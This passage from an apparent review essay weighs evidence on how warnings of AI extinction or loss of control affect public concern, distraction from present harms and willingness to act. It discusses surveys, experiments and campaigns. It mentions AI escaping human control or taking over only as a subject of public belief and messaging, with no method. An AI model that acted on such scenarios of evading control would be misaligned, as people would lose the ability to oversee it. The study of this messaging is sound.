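Critics answer that the strongest wording often goes beyond the evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarising both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates AI 2027, because people keep control in one of its two endings. His reading does illustrate a drawback of dramatic scenarios, since readers may remember the worst ending as the prediction.

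Certainty of doom is a minority view among researchers. A 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right, and the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, honestly states what they think, but anyone who presents it as the general view of experts is overclaiming.

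Strong language might also make speakers less credible. *Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. *Big bang, low bar* includes both among its examples, but adds that officials in the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk by then. So strong language hadn't kept the people who used it out of those discussions.

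The loss of trust could come later, when a prediction fails. AI 2027 has already changed its dates several times. To measure the damage, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, and none of the experiments below did so. Mild language has a similar, equally untested risk. If a disaster happened, people might stop trusting the experts who had called the risk a governance challenge.

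### Distraction from present harms

The most common objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes this objection premise by premise. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did attract money, that wouldn't mean anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives use existential risk to argue for regulating themselves.

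Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, two with Americans and one with Americans and Britons, with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in content but not in tone.

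The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
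| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. They didn't consistently reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first study they increased it. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

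The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It would matter if it were real, since it's larger than any of the increases measured on the same 1–10 scale. But the third study, with more people, found a small rise. Its reported P value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 points unlikely.

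Some readers have overstated these results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that devotes its only hearing to extinction has no time left for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction between individuals and institutions. It reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and it treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Answering that question would require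 budgets and legislative records rather than surveys of individuals. The objection has therefore failed its main test for individuals but remains untested for institutions.

### Fear, fatalism and action

Many people already believe the warning. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control. At least a tenth of the sample therefore gave that answer about loss of control but not about destruction, so many people already distinguish the two. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles asks why such a frightening belief seems to change so little. Wiblin thinks people feel powerless and do not yet care enough about the subject for governments to notice.

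In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and campaigning, blame the message. They asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would be most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

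They suggest that the existential messages ranked low because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. A forced ranking also has to put something last, and it can't show whether the existential messages moved people more than no message would have. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

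A randomised trial provides similar evidence. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. These scores are not percentages of people who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The group ran the trial to help campaigners overcome the "mobilization gap" between concern and action described in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

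This is the best evidence so far that extinction is a poor subject for recruiting the general public, but it doesn't show that fatalism is the reason. Readers may have felt that nothing could be done, or they may have found extinction unlikely or too far off. In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms happening now. A direct test of fatalism would ask people who accept that the risk is real whether they think anyone can still reduce it.

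Other evidence for a public backlash is weaker. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also cites Seismic Foundation surveys in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at that foundation, write that such concern has held steady at around 60%.

Blunt warnings seem to change what some people believe. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares spoke about the book and then answered questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the audience had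 chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how the general public would react.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about an individual victim increased it more than those with statistics. This is a problem for warnings about extinction, which would kill everyone. But *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

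Each of these experiments changed the subject or the story, not just the name of the danger. To test whether "catastrophe" works better or worse than "loss of control", researchers would have to describe the same scenario to several groups and vary only that phrase. They could then ask people what they thought would happen, how likely it was, how far they trusted the speaker and what they were prepared to do. The low score for extinction doesn't show that a milder name for the same event would have scored higher, since it might have left readers equally unmoved and less well informed.

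A message that suits the public may not suit legislators. With a team of three, the campaign group ControlAI used warnings about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. Speakers can also mention both present and future harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on American focus groups held in July and August 2026. The story that worked for both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, children and privacy, went on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are small and the report gives no effect sizes, but a larger experiment could easily test this order.
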